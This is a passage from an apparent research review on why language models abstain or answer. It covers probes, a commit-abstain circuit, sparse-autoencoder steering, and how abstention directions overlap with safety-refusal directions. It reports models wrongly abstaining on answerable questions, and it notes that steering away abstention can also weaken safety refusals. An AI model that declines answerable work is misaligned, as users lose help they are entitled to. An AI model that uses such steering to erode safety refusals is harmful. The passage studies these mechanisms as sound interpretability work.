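Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They removed from Flan-UL2's final-layer state everything a linear probe could use to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The F1 of its replies on SQuAD2 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while its answers to answerable questions got only slightly worse. The information therefore affects the reply, but the test was in the final layer, where any change can alter the first word directly. It doesn't show that a signal in an earlier layer leads to the abstention.

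Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for the signal throughout the model. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and read the hidden states at the chat-format tokens between the user's message and the reply. For each layer and position, they calculated

direction = average state for unanswerable questions − average state for answerable questions.

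This gave them many candidate directions, and they kept the one that, when added to the hidden states, most increased the probability that the reply would begin with "unanswerable". The best directions consistently came from near the middle of the model. To classify a new question, they took the dot product of its hidden state with the chosen direction (scaled to length 1) and called the question unanswerable if the result exceeded a threshold.

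Within a single question set, the direction caught 83.6% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma, slightly fewer than an ordinary trained probe. On new question sets, the probe's rate fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%, so the direction seems to depend less on the details of one set. Of 100 of its mistakes that the researchers examined by hand, 26 came from wrong labels in the data.

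It is harder to say whether the direction represents "the answer is missing" or "the reply will be an abstention". The prompts told the models to abstain if the passage lacked the answer, so the models were more likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues then picked the direction for its effect on abstention. Comparing unanswerable questions that a model answered anyway with those on which it abstained would help to separate the two possibilities.

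### The margin between answering and abstaining

To find out whether a signal comes before the decision, researchers also need a measure of the decision. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, supply one. They collected 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treated every other token as the opening of an answer. At the last prompt token, they calculated

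margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token.

Suppose a model receives the guitar question without a passage and scores "Jimi" at 6.0, "Pete" at 3.5, "Unfortunately" at 4.5 and "I" at 4.0. The margin is 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5, so the model leans towards answering, and "Jimi" is about 4.5 times as likely as "Unfortunately" (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5). If adding the Beatty passage changes "Jimi" to 5.0 and "Unfortunately" to 7.0, and these are still the top scores for answering and abstaining, the margin becomes −2.0 and the model leans towards abstaining. The margin alone doesn't show how much of the change came from weaker support for Hendrix and how much from stronger support for abstaining.

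The measure would also misclassify "The passage does not mention this", because "The" isn't one of the 17 tokens. This seems to matter little in practice. Nguyen and colleagues compared the margin with full replies from ten instruction-tuned models on three question sets, and its sign matched whether the model answered or declined in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began like an answer and then turned into a refusal.

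They then used AUROC to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The mean over the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.811, with a range from 0.640 to 0.913.

Even so, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues concentrate on these errors, which they call unsupported commitment. Averages of their published rates show that the opposite error was just as common:

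| Question set | Unanswerable, but leaned towards answering (%) | Answerable, but leaned towards abstaining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ: general questions without a passage | 33 | 24 |
| SQuAD2: one related passage | 39 | 22 |
| MuSiQue: several passages, sometimes with one fact missing | 10 | 42 |
| All three | 27 | 29 |

On MuSiQue, models wrongly abstained far more often than they wrongly answered, even though the passages contained every fact needed for the answerable questions. The paper's title mentions only the second kind of error, hallucinating instead of abstaining.

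### Which parts of the model produce the margin

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a model contains a feed-forward block, which processes each position by itself. Each of these components adds a vector to the hidden state, so the final state is the sum of everything the components have added. A token's score is the dot product of this state with the token's vector u, so the margin splits into a sum if the final rescaling step stays constant:

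contribution of a component = (u for the answering token − u for the abstaining token) · the component's output

margin = a constant + the contributions of all the components.

With invented numbers for a model of only four components, the two margins for the guitar question could arise like this:

| | No passage | Beatty passage |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early feed-forward block | 3.0 | 2.5 |
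| Middle attention head | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Late attention head | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Late feed-forward block | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Margin | 1.5 | −2.0 |

In one of the paper's real cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered "Yes" to the open research question of whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. A single feed-forward block in layer 19 contributed +8.3 to a margin of +7.9, and two later blocks contributed −2.3 and −2.7, too little to reverse it.

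Nguyen and colleagues found a similar order more generally. For unanswerable questions, they added up the contributions layer by layer and compared cases where the model correctly abstained with cases where it wrongly answered. In both groups, the running total moved towards answering until about 80% of the model's depth. It then fell sharply for the abstentions but kept rising for a while for the wrong answers.

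Together with the work of Lavi and colleagues, this is the best evidence that a signal appears in an earlier layer than the decision. Both studies tested Gemma 3 12B. Lavi and colleagues could detect near the middle of the model that an answer was missing, while the margin separates abstentions from answers only towards the end. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts. The running total also counts only what each component adds directly to the scores. A middle-layer component could add nothing directly and still determine what the late components add, in which case the decision would in effect occur earlier.

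### Finding the circuit

A contribution to the sum doesn't show that a component matters to the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, since it may be the same for both. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of 72 to 87 candidates per model. A gate multiplies the component's output by a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The procedure had three steps:

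1. With the model's weights frozen, they adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that setting, they continued the adjustment twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate.
3. They called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. They discarded components whose gates simply followed the pressure.

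They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight. The result, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components. The circuit's contributions alone give the correct sign of the margin in 88.4% of cases.

The names of the two groups are misleading. Suppose a component contributes 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones, as a detector of missing answers should. Its gate stays open because this helps to separate the two kinds of question, so the component counts as commitment-promoting even though it only pushes towards abstention. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a label depends on which kind of question has the higher contribution, whatever its sign. They give the reverse example of a component that pushes towards answering on every question but counts as abstention-promoting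 because it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones.

This may explain an ablation result that the researchers call counterintuitive. Deleting the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of all test cases from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, a net shift in the direction the group's name suggests. Deleting the commitment-promoting components also led to more answering, although it should have led to more abstention. It switched 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for deleting the same number of random components and 0.03 for deleting the abstention-promoting group. The components that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions therefore seem to be mostly in the "commitment-promoting" group, and some of them probably push towards abstention when an answer is missing.

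Some evidence supports the names. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of the abstention-promoting group by up to three, wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. Strengthening the other group reduced wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0%. But the running totals are stronger evidence than these labels for the paper's broader account, in which abstention-promoting components act late and fail to overcome earlier commitment.

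Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to decide whether to abstain, using the circuit's separate contributions as input. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit was no better than the margin. The separate contributions evidently contain information that the model loses when it adds them together.

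It is less clear how much of that information concerns passages. Accuracy rose by 22 percentage points on KUQ, which has no passages, but by only 8 on SQuAD2 and 7 on MuSiQue. KUQ's unanswerable questions are about things like unsolved problems and future events, so their wording alone may be enough to identify them. None of the comparison methods relied only on wording.

### Why a model may not use a signal that a probe can read

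Some models rarely abstain on unanswerable questions, even when a probe can detect those questions from the models' hidden states. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, a direction in the hidden states separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, but the models abstained on just 11.4% of the unanswerable ones.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead a model to abstain, even when it notices that a question may be unanswerable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models mathematical problems with no solution. One was to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, with no definition of that operation. The prompt instructed the models to reply "I don't know" to such problems, but on the main test set the models did so only 17% to 54% of the time. In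 some attempts, they invented the missing information. In others, they reasoned in circles until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after writing that the problem might lack sufficient information. When the researchers interrupted these circular attempts and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly abstained at some point on more than half of the problems.

Liu and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states from the reasoning. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. This signal comes before the final answer but after the model has started writing. By then the hidden states also reflect the model's remarks about missing information, so the probes may partly be detecting those remarks.

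Several things could keep a model from acting on such a signal. Other contributions may outweigh it, as in the multiple sclerosis example. The prompt may give the model no reason to abstain, as with Flan-T5 before the hint. Or the components that produce abstentions may not respond to the signal at all.

Du and Hu (2026) argue in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* that models register when a problem is impossible, but that this signal doesn't reach the mechanism for refusing. They tested mathematics and coding problems with no valid answer, such as cot(−540°), which is undefined but which a model may give as 0. In 11 models, a single direction separated possible from impossible problems before the reply began, with a mean AUROC of 0.939. They compared it with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, which other researchers had linked to safety refusals. The mean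 cosine similarity was 0.087, so the two directions are almost at right angles.

The low similarity to safety refusal is weak evidence for this, since an undefined cotangent has little in common with a dangerous request. A more relevant comparison is with the direction that separates replies that acknowledge a problem is invalid from replies that answer it anyway. The mean similarity to that direction was 0.40, which suggests a partial connection.

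Du and Hu could also tell from six base models whether a problem was impossible, with a mean AUROC of about 0.98. This supports the idea that instruction tuning teaches models to respond to information they already have. However, this evidence comes from impossible problems, and the results for SQuAD2 passages were much weaker. The models abstained on so few SQuAD2 questions that the researchers couldn't properly test what suppresses an abstention.

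A model might abstain without any signal that the passage is useless. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on these mechanisms, including a finding that one model declines by default and answers only when features for a familiar person or thing suppress that default. In a model like this, the Beatty passage could cause an abstention just by weakening the features for Hendrix or Monterey. A probe might still detect that the passage is useless, but that information would not have caused the abstention.

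### What a probe has to rule out

A probe finds any difference that predicts its labels, including ones the researcher didn't mean to measure. Unanswerable questions may, for example, be longer, harder or differently worded. Du and Hu tested for length and difficulty. Their method still reached an AUROC of 0.80 on arithmetic problems matched for length. It separated impossible problems from possible ones (0.96) much better than hard problems from easy ones (0.61), so it wasn't simply measuring difficulty.

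A probe that seems to detect useless passages may detect only that the passage and the question share few words or concern different subjects. Using near misses, which are useless passages on the right subject, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a passage that contains the answer may still match the question more closely. Like Yeh and Li, neither Slobodkin and colleagues nor Lavi and colleagues compare their probes with a classifier based on similarity alone. Slobodkin and colleagues did compare their probe with one on the model's first layer, but at that layer the position they read has received no information from the passage, so the first-layer probe was almost certain to fail.

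A probe for "unanswerable" can also succeed by predicting the coming reply, if the model abstains on most unanswerable questions. Comparing prompts that lead to the same kind of reply, such as answerable and unanswerable questions that the model answers, addresses this problem. Testing on new question sets also helps, as the 30% fall in the ordinary probe's performance shows. Interventions are still needed to test whether the model uses the information. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a direction for unanswerability makes models abstain, even on trivia questions that they had been answering.

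### Random passages and questions the model can answer

None of these studies gave models random passages, so they don't directly test Yeh and Li's claim. A random passage should be easier to recognise as useless than a near miss, and the high abstention rates for random passages suggest that it is. But a random passage may not produce a strong signal along a direction learned from near misses. That direction represents the difference between a passage with the answer and one on the same subject without it, whereas a passage about Warren Beatty is on a different subject from both.

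A further limitation is that many of the unanswerable questions, such as KUQ's unsolved problems or the altered questions in SQuAD2, have no correct answer, so abstaining on them is never an over-refusal. The closest match to the guitar question is in the Natural Questions data that Slobodkin and colleagues built and Lavi and colleagues reused. One question asks when the NBA added the three-point line, and the passage describes a three-point line in an indoor soccer league. The dataset labels this question unanswerable, but a model may well have learned the date in training. Neither study separates the questions a model could answer without the passage from those it couldn't.

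A model's knowledge may leave its own readable signal. *No Answer Needed* reports probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct from the question alone, before the model generates any text. The probes worked for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and those trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions.

Researchers could use both kinds of probe on questions that a model answers correctly without a passage, then add a random passage and track the two signals through the layers. If the passage lowers the model's confidence, the signal for a correct answer should weaken before the margin shifts towards abstaining. If the model detects that the passage is useless, the signal for a missing answer should rise first, and the signal for a correct answer could stay just as strong. The second probe would need testing on prompts that contain passages, since its success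 with bare questions doesn't guarantee that it works when a thousand words of unrelated text come first.

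## Experiments that change the activations

If a signal inside a model causes it to abstain, changing the signal should change the reply. Researchers have added vectors to hidden states to make models abstain on questions they had been answering, and answer questions they had been declining. Few of these experiments involved retrieved passages. The most relevant are in *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which found single features that switch abstention on and off while a passage is in the prompt.

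### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state holds information about many things at once, and a single number in it rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the state as a sum of recurring patterns, or features. Its encoder gives each feature a strength, and its decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the state:

strengths = σ(W_enc · hidden state + b_enc)

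rebuilt state = W_dec · strengths + b_dec.

The W and b terms are numbers that the autoencoder learns in training, and σ sets weak strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the second line amounts to

hidden state ≈ constant + strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

The autoencoder is called "sparse" because it is trained to rebuild states accurately with only a few features active at a time. For the guitar question, the sum might be 5 times a "rock music" direction plus 3 times an "asks for a person" direction, with almost every other strength at zero. These labels are invented for the example; the autoencoder supplies only directions, and researchers have to work out what each one represents.

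Xin and colleagues used published autoencoders for all 32 layers of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, which gives about a million in total. To find the features related to abstention, they took questions from SQuAD, the predecessor of SQuAD2, and paired each with either its own paragraph or an unhelpful one from Wikipedia. They used a search model to select unhelpful paragraphs that were similar to the question, so these were distracting passages, more like the Monterey programme notes than the Beatty text. The prompt's instructions ended with "If there is no relevant information in the given passage, output 'Unknown'."

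They then collected 500 abstentions, in which the model wrote "Unknown", and 500 answers that it took from the passage. For each feature, they calculated

separation score = share of abstentions in which the feature is active − share of passage-based answers in which it is active,

reading the feature at the last prompt token. A feature that is active in 70% of the abstentions and 10% of the answers scores 0.6. A negative score means that the feature is more active when the model answers. Only about one feature in a thousand scored above 0.2 or below −0.2, and most of those were in the middle layers.

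### Switching abstention on and off

To test a feature, Xin and colleagues added its direction to the hidden state:

new hidden state = hidden state + α × direction of the feature.

The number α sets the strength of the push. They chose a value between 1 and 80 for each feature, using separate questions, because larger values could garble the output. They then tried one feature at a time on 300 questions and compared the results with those of random features in the same layer.

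Several features linked to answering turned nearly all of the model's abstentions into answers. They worked best in the early and middle layers. Features linked to abstaining had the opposite effect, and some turned more than 90% of answers into "Unknown". These were mostly in the middle layers, with another group in the last three. Random features had a much weaker effect.

The researchers counted a reply as a successful answer if enough of its words appeared in the passage, even if it was wrong. In one example, the question was what kind of movement an electron lacks in its ground state (the answer is angular momentum), and the passage was about electrons spiralling through a field. The model first replied "Unknown", and after the intervention it replied "Helical trajectory". Similarly, the intervention might lead a model given the Beatty passage to name Warren Beatty as the man who burnt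 his guitar. The intervention stops the model from abstaining, but there is no evidence that it recovers an answer the model had already learned.

Another of their experiments comes closer to doing that. Xin and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly on its own but wrongly with a distracting passage, and amplified features linked to answers from memory. In the paper's example, the question is which company used Saint Helena as an important port. A passage about the island's shipping led the model to reply "Royal Mail Ship", and the intervention changed this to the correct "East India Company". These interventions succeeded less often than the others, but they show that a model can have the right answer available while it gives a wrong one from the passage. The researchers did not try amplifying the memory features on questions where the passage had made the model abstain,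 which would have directly tested over-refusal.

The same features worked in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, with similar success rates from layer to layer. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have reused a mechanism that the base model already had. This is compatible with Yeh and Li's finding that base models rarely abstained, because a base model may have the mechanism but seldom use it. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the base model wrote "Unknown" often enough to supply hundreds of examples, probably because the prompt told it exactly when to.

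The interventions also worked in longer prompts with two to five passages, where the best features succeeded about 80% of the time or more on average.

### From "Unknown" to "NULL"

A feature can make a model write "Unknown" without having anything to do with a decision to abstain. In the final layer, the score of a token is roughly the dot product of its vector u with the hidden state, so adding a direction changes the score by a fixed amount:

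new score for "Unknown" = old score + α × (u for "Unknown" · direction of the feature).

If the dot product is 0.2 and α is 40, the score of "Unknown" rises by 8, which makes it about 3,000 times as likely as before relative to a word whose score stays the same. Any model would then write "Unknown", however useful the passage was.

Xin and colleagues found a simple way to detect such features. They changed the requested response in the prompt from "Unknown" to "NULL", and picked 300 questions that the model answered from the passage under both prompts. They then amplified 11 features that had produced "Unknown" more than 90% of the time. A feature that controls the choice to abstain should now produce "NULL".

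The five features from layers 12 to 19 carried over to the new prompt much better than the six from layers 22 to 31, whose success rates fell to about zero. One question was what IRC stands for, and the passage was about infrared remote controls. Without an intervention, the model answered "Infrared Remote Control". A feature in layer 15 changed this to "NULL", as the prompt required. A feature in layer 29 still produced "Unknown", and one in layer 31 made the model repeat "unknown".

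So the later features mostly promote a particular word, while at least some of the earlier ones affect whether the model gives the reply that the prompt specifies for missing information. This fits the evidence that probes can detect a missing answer near the middle of a model, before the late layers determine the first word.

### Attention to the passage and to the word "Unknown"

To see how the features work, Xin and colleagues looked at four attention heads, in layers 16 to 26, that copy words from the prompt into the reply. They found these heads by checking how often the token a head attended to most was also the next token the model wrote.

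When the model answered from the passage, these heads attended strongly to the passage and little to the word "Unknown" in the instructions. When it abstained, they attended less to the passage and more to "Unknown". Amplifying a feature linked to abstention shifted their attention from the passage to "Unknown", and amplifying one linked to answering shifted it back. Amplifying random features made no significant difference.

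In this experiment, the model abstained partly by copying. The heads could copy a word from the passage or from the instructions, and the features influenced which source they used. The features in layers 29 to 31 can't work this way, because those layers come after all four heads and so can't affect where the heads attend before the first word. These features presumably raise the score of "Unknown" more directly, which would explain why they failed when the word changed.

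The copying also limits what the experiment can show about abstention in general. The prompt supplied the word and included an instruction to use it. Without such a word, the heads would have had nothing to copy, and the model would have had to produce a reply such as "The passage does not mention this" in some other way. The "NULL" test has the same limit, because its prompt also supplied a word. It is not known whether the same features control abstentions that a model phrases itself.

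### Familiar names and the tendency to decline

A model might also abstain because it fails to recognise what the question is about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that mark familiar and unfamiliar names. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, without giving them any passages. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

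They calculated separation scores much as Xin and colleagues later did, and kept the features that worked across all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best features again came from the middle layers.

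The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features also affected abstention in the chat model. On 100 questions about unknown names, amplifying the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B raised abstention to almost 100%. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

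The vector added in these interventions was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the result might be weak evidence of how the model behaves normally. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in a different test by editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. Abstention on unknown names fell sharply, so the direction seems to contribute to abstention even without amplification.

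Amplifying the unknown-name feature also interfered with recall. Some attention heads fetch facts about a name, and they attend more strongly to familiar names. The amplification reduced this attention even when the name was familiar. This may have made the answer harder to recall, so the resulting abstention doesn't show that the model declined while the answer was still available.

Interventions also support the idea that features for familiar things suppress a default tendency to decline. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports that these interventions produced both refusals and invented answers.

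A random passage may weaken such features, for example those for Monterey Pop, but this is still only a hypothesis. Kukreja and colleagues' results for irrelevant text make it plausible. However, Ferrando and colleagues used no passages, and the other interventions concern name recognition, not the effect of irrelevant text.

An easy way to test part of this explanation is to put the Beatty passage after the question. The hidden states at "Monterey Pop" depend only on the text up to that point, so the passage could no longer change them. If the model still abstains, weaker features at that name can't be the reason, although later positions might still take less information from it. Researchers could also leave the passage in front, amplify the known-name feature and see whether the model answers "Jimi Hendrix" again. That feature had only a slight effect in Gemma, so amplifying it might not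 be enough.

### How abstention relates to safety refusal

Abstentions and safety refusals look alike, so a feature that seems to control abstention might control whether the model declines for any reason. Researchers have therefore computed a direction for each, usually by subtracting one average hidden state from another, as Lavi and colleagues did, and compared the two directions by cosine similarity.

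*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* used pairs of prompts that differ in one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. It used 64 such pairs to compute a direction for each of three reasons to decline: ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. These directions changed the behaviour of Qwen3-4B more than directions from unmatched prompts did, and random directions had no clear effect.

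Adding the direction could also change the model's written reasoning. One vague question was about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. Without the added direction, the model reasoned to a wrong date and gave it confidently. With the ambiguity direction added, it wrote that several pieces of legislation could fit and asked which one the user meant. This looks more like a change in how the model treats the question than a stock refusal, though it is a single example.

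Lim and colleagues asked whether different kinds of unanswerable question have something in common. They computed one direction from SQuAD2 questions whose passages lack the answer, a second from mathematical problems with no solution, and a third from questions with false premises. They scaled the three to the same length and used singular value decomposition to find the line that best fits them, which gave a shared abstention direction. This shared direction accounted for 55% to 67% of the three directions' combined squared length and was almost identical to their plain average.

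These are the overlaps that the studies report:

| Directions compared | Study | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity and missing knowledge | *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* | 0.16 |
| Missing knowledge and safety | *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* | 0.19 |
| Ambiguity and safety | *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* | 0.09 |
| Missing answer, unsolvable problem and false premise, in pairs | Lim and colleagues | 0.24 to 0.57 |
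| Shared abstention direction and safety | Lim and colleagues | 0.25 to 0.68 |

In Qwen3-4B, the similarity between a random direction and any of these is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.19 is far above chance, though still far from identity. The square of the similarity gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is about 4% for a similarity of 0.19 and 46% for 0.68.

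Lim and colleagues may find more overlap with safety partly because they took harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections. They acknowledge that their safety direction can therefore include differences in subject and style. The models also differ, and the highest value, 0.68, is for Gemma 3 12B alone.

Adding the shared abstention direction made the models abstain on most questions where they had not done so before. They abstained on 78% to 100% of these questions in the three sets used to derive the direction, and on 88% to 93% in TriviaQA, which was not used to derive it. Adding a random direction of the same size never raised abstention above 13% in the first three sets. Lim and colleagues did not check whether the original answers were correct, so these figures are not rates of over-refusal. Some of the abstentions were also only partial, as Qwen3.5 9B often rejected the question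 and then answered it anyway.

Abstention and safety refusal differ more clearly in the replies than in the similarities. Llama 3.1 8B was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (the answer is Cleopatra). With the abstention direction added, it replied that there was "no record of any famous historical figure" who fitted. With the safety direction added at the same strength, it replied, "I can't provide information on that." Between 87% and 96% of replies under the abstention direction cited missing information, uncertainty or a false premise, while nearly all replies under the safety direction cited safety.

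Other comparisons also suggest partial overlap. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports that Son and colleagues found a large component common to refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety, with differences emerging mainly in late layers. According to Lim and colleagues, Muhammad Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* (2026) concluded that the two kinds of refusal don't depend on the same dominant direction. These findings are compatible because two directions can share a component and still differ.

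The number of directions needed to control refusal may also vary. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in two models, but that even five could not reliably control what they call general refusal, which means obeying an instruction to refuse every request, including a harmless one to compare nuclear fission and fusion. Like Xin and colleagues' prompt, this instruction tells the model when to decline, although the reason for declining is not a lack of evidence. A direction found under one instruction may therefore not control abstention under another.

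Weakening abstention can also weaken safety refusal, as Lim and colleagues found, so developers who try to reduce over-refusal need to check both. Retrieval itself can also lower safety refusal. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found lower refusal rates in five models once they could search Wikipedia or the web, and *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that retrieval led to more unsafe replies in eight of eleven models. Useless passages often raise abstention, however, so supplied text can have opposite effects on the two kinds of refusal.

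### What the interventions show about cause

The experiments establish that some features and directions control abstention. Adding them can make a model abstain, and removing the unknown-name direction prevented abstentions. But the experiments don't establish that a signal of useless passages normally determines how active these features and directions are.

Xin and colleagues' separation score compares abstentions with answers taken from the passage. The abstentions presumably came mostly with unhelpful passages and the answers mostly with helpful ones, so a feature could score highly either because it responds to the passage or because it reflects the coming reply. As with probes, comparing helpful and unhelpful passages that lead to the same kind of reply would address this. If cancelling the signal found this way made the model name Hendrix, that would be good evidence for Yeh and Li's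 claim. If the model named Beatty, the intervention would only have stopped it from abstaining.

The choice of passage also matters. Xin and colleagues used distracting passages, and none of the interventions described here used random ones. Random passages would give researchers many lost answers to try to recover, at least in some models. An and colleagues asked models harmless questions from Natural Questions and told them to use only the supplied documents. Llama 3 8B answered 65.2% correctly when the documents contained the answer and 0.3% when they were five random ones, while Phi-3 Medium answered 28.8% correctly with random documents. These scores don't separate abstentions from wrong answers, and they include questions the models could not have answered without documents.

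A model can say that a passage lacks the answer even when the answer is there. In one of Lim and colleagues' examples, the passage stated that a computer network called the vBNS had installed a new kind of high-speed link in February 1999, and the question was what the network installed that year. Llama 3.1 8B did not abstain at first, but after the researchers added the direction they had computed from SQuAD2, it replied that there was "no information in the text" about any such installation. The same words in response to the Beatty passage are therefore not proof that the model has detected a useless text.
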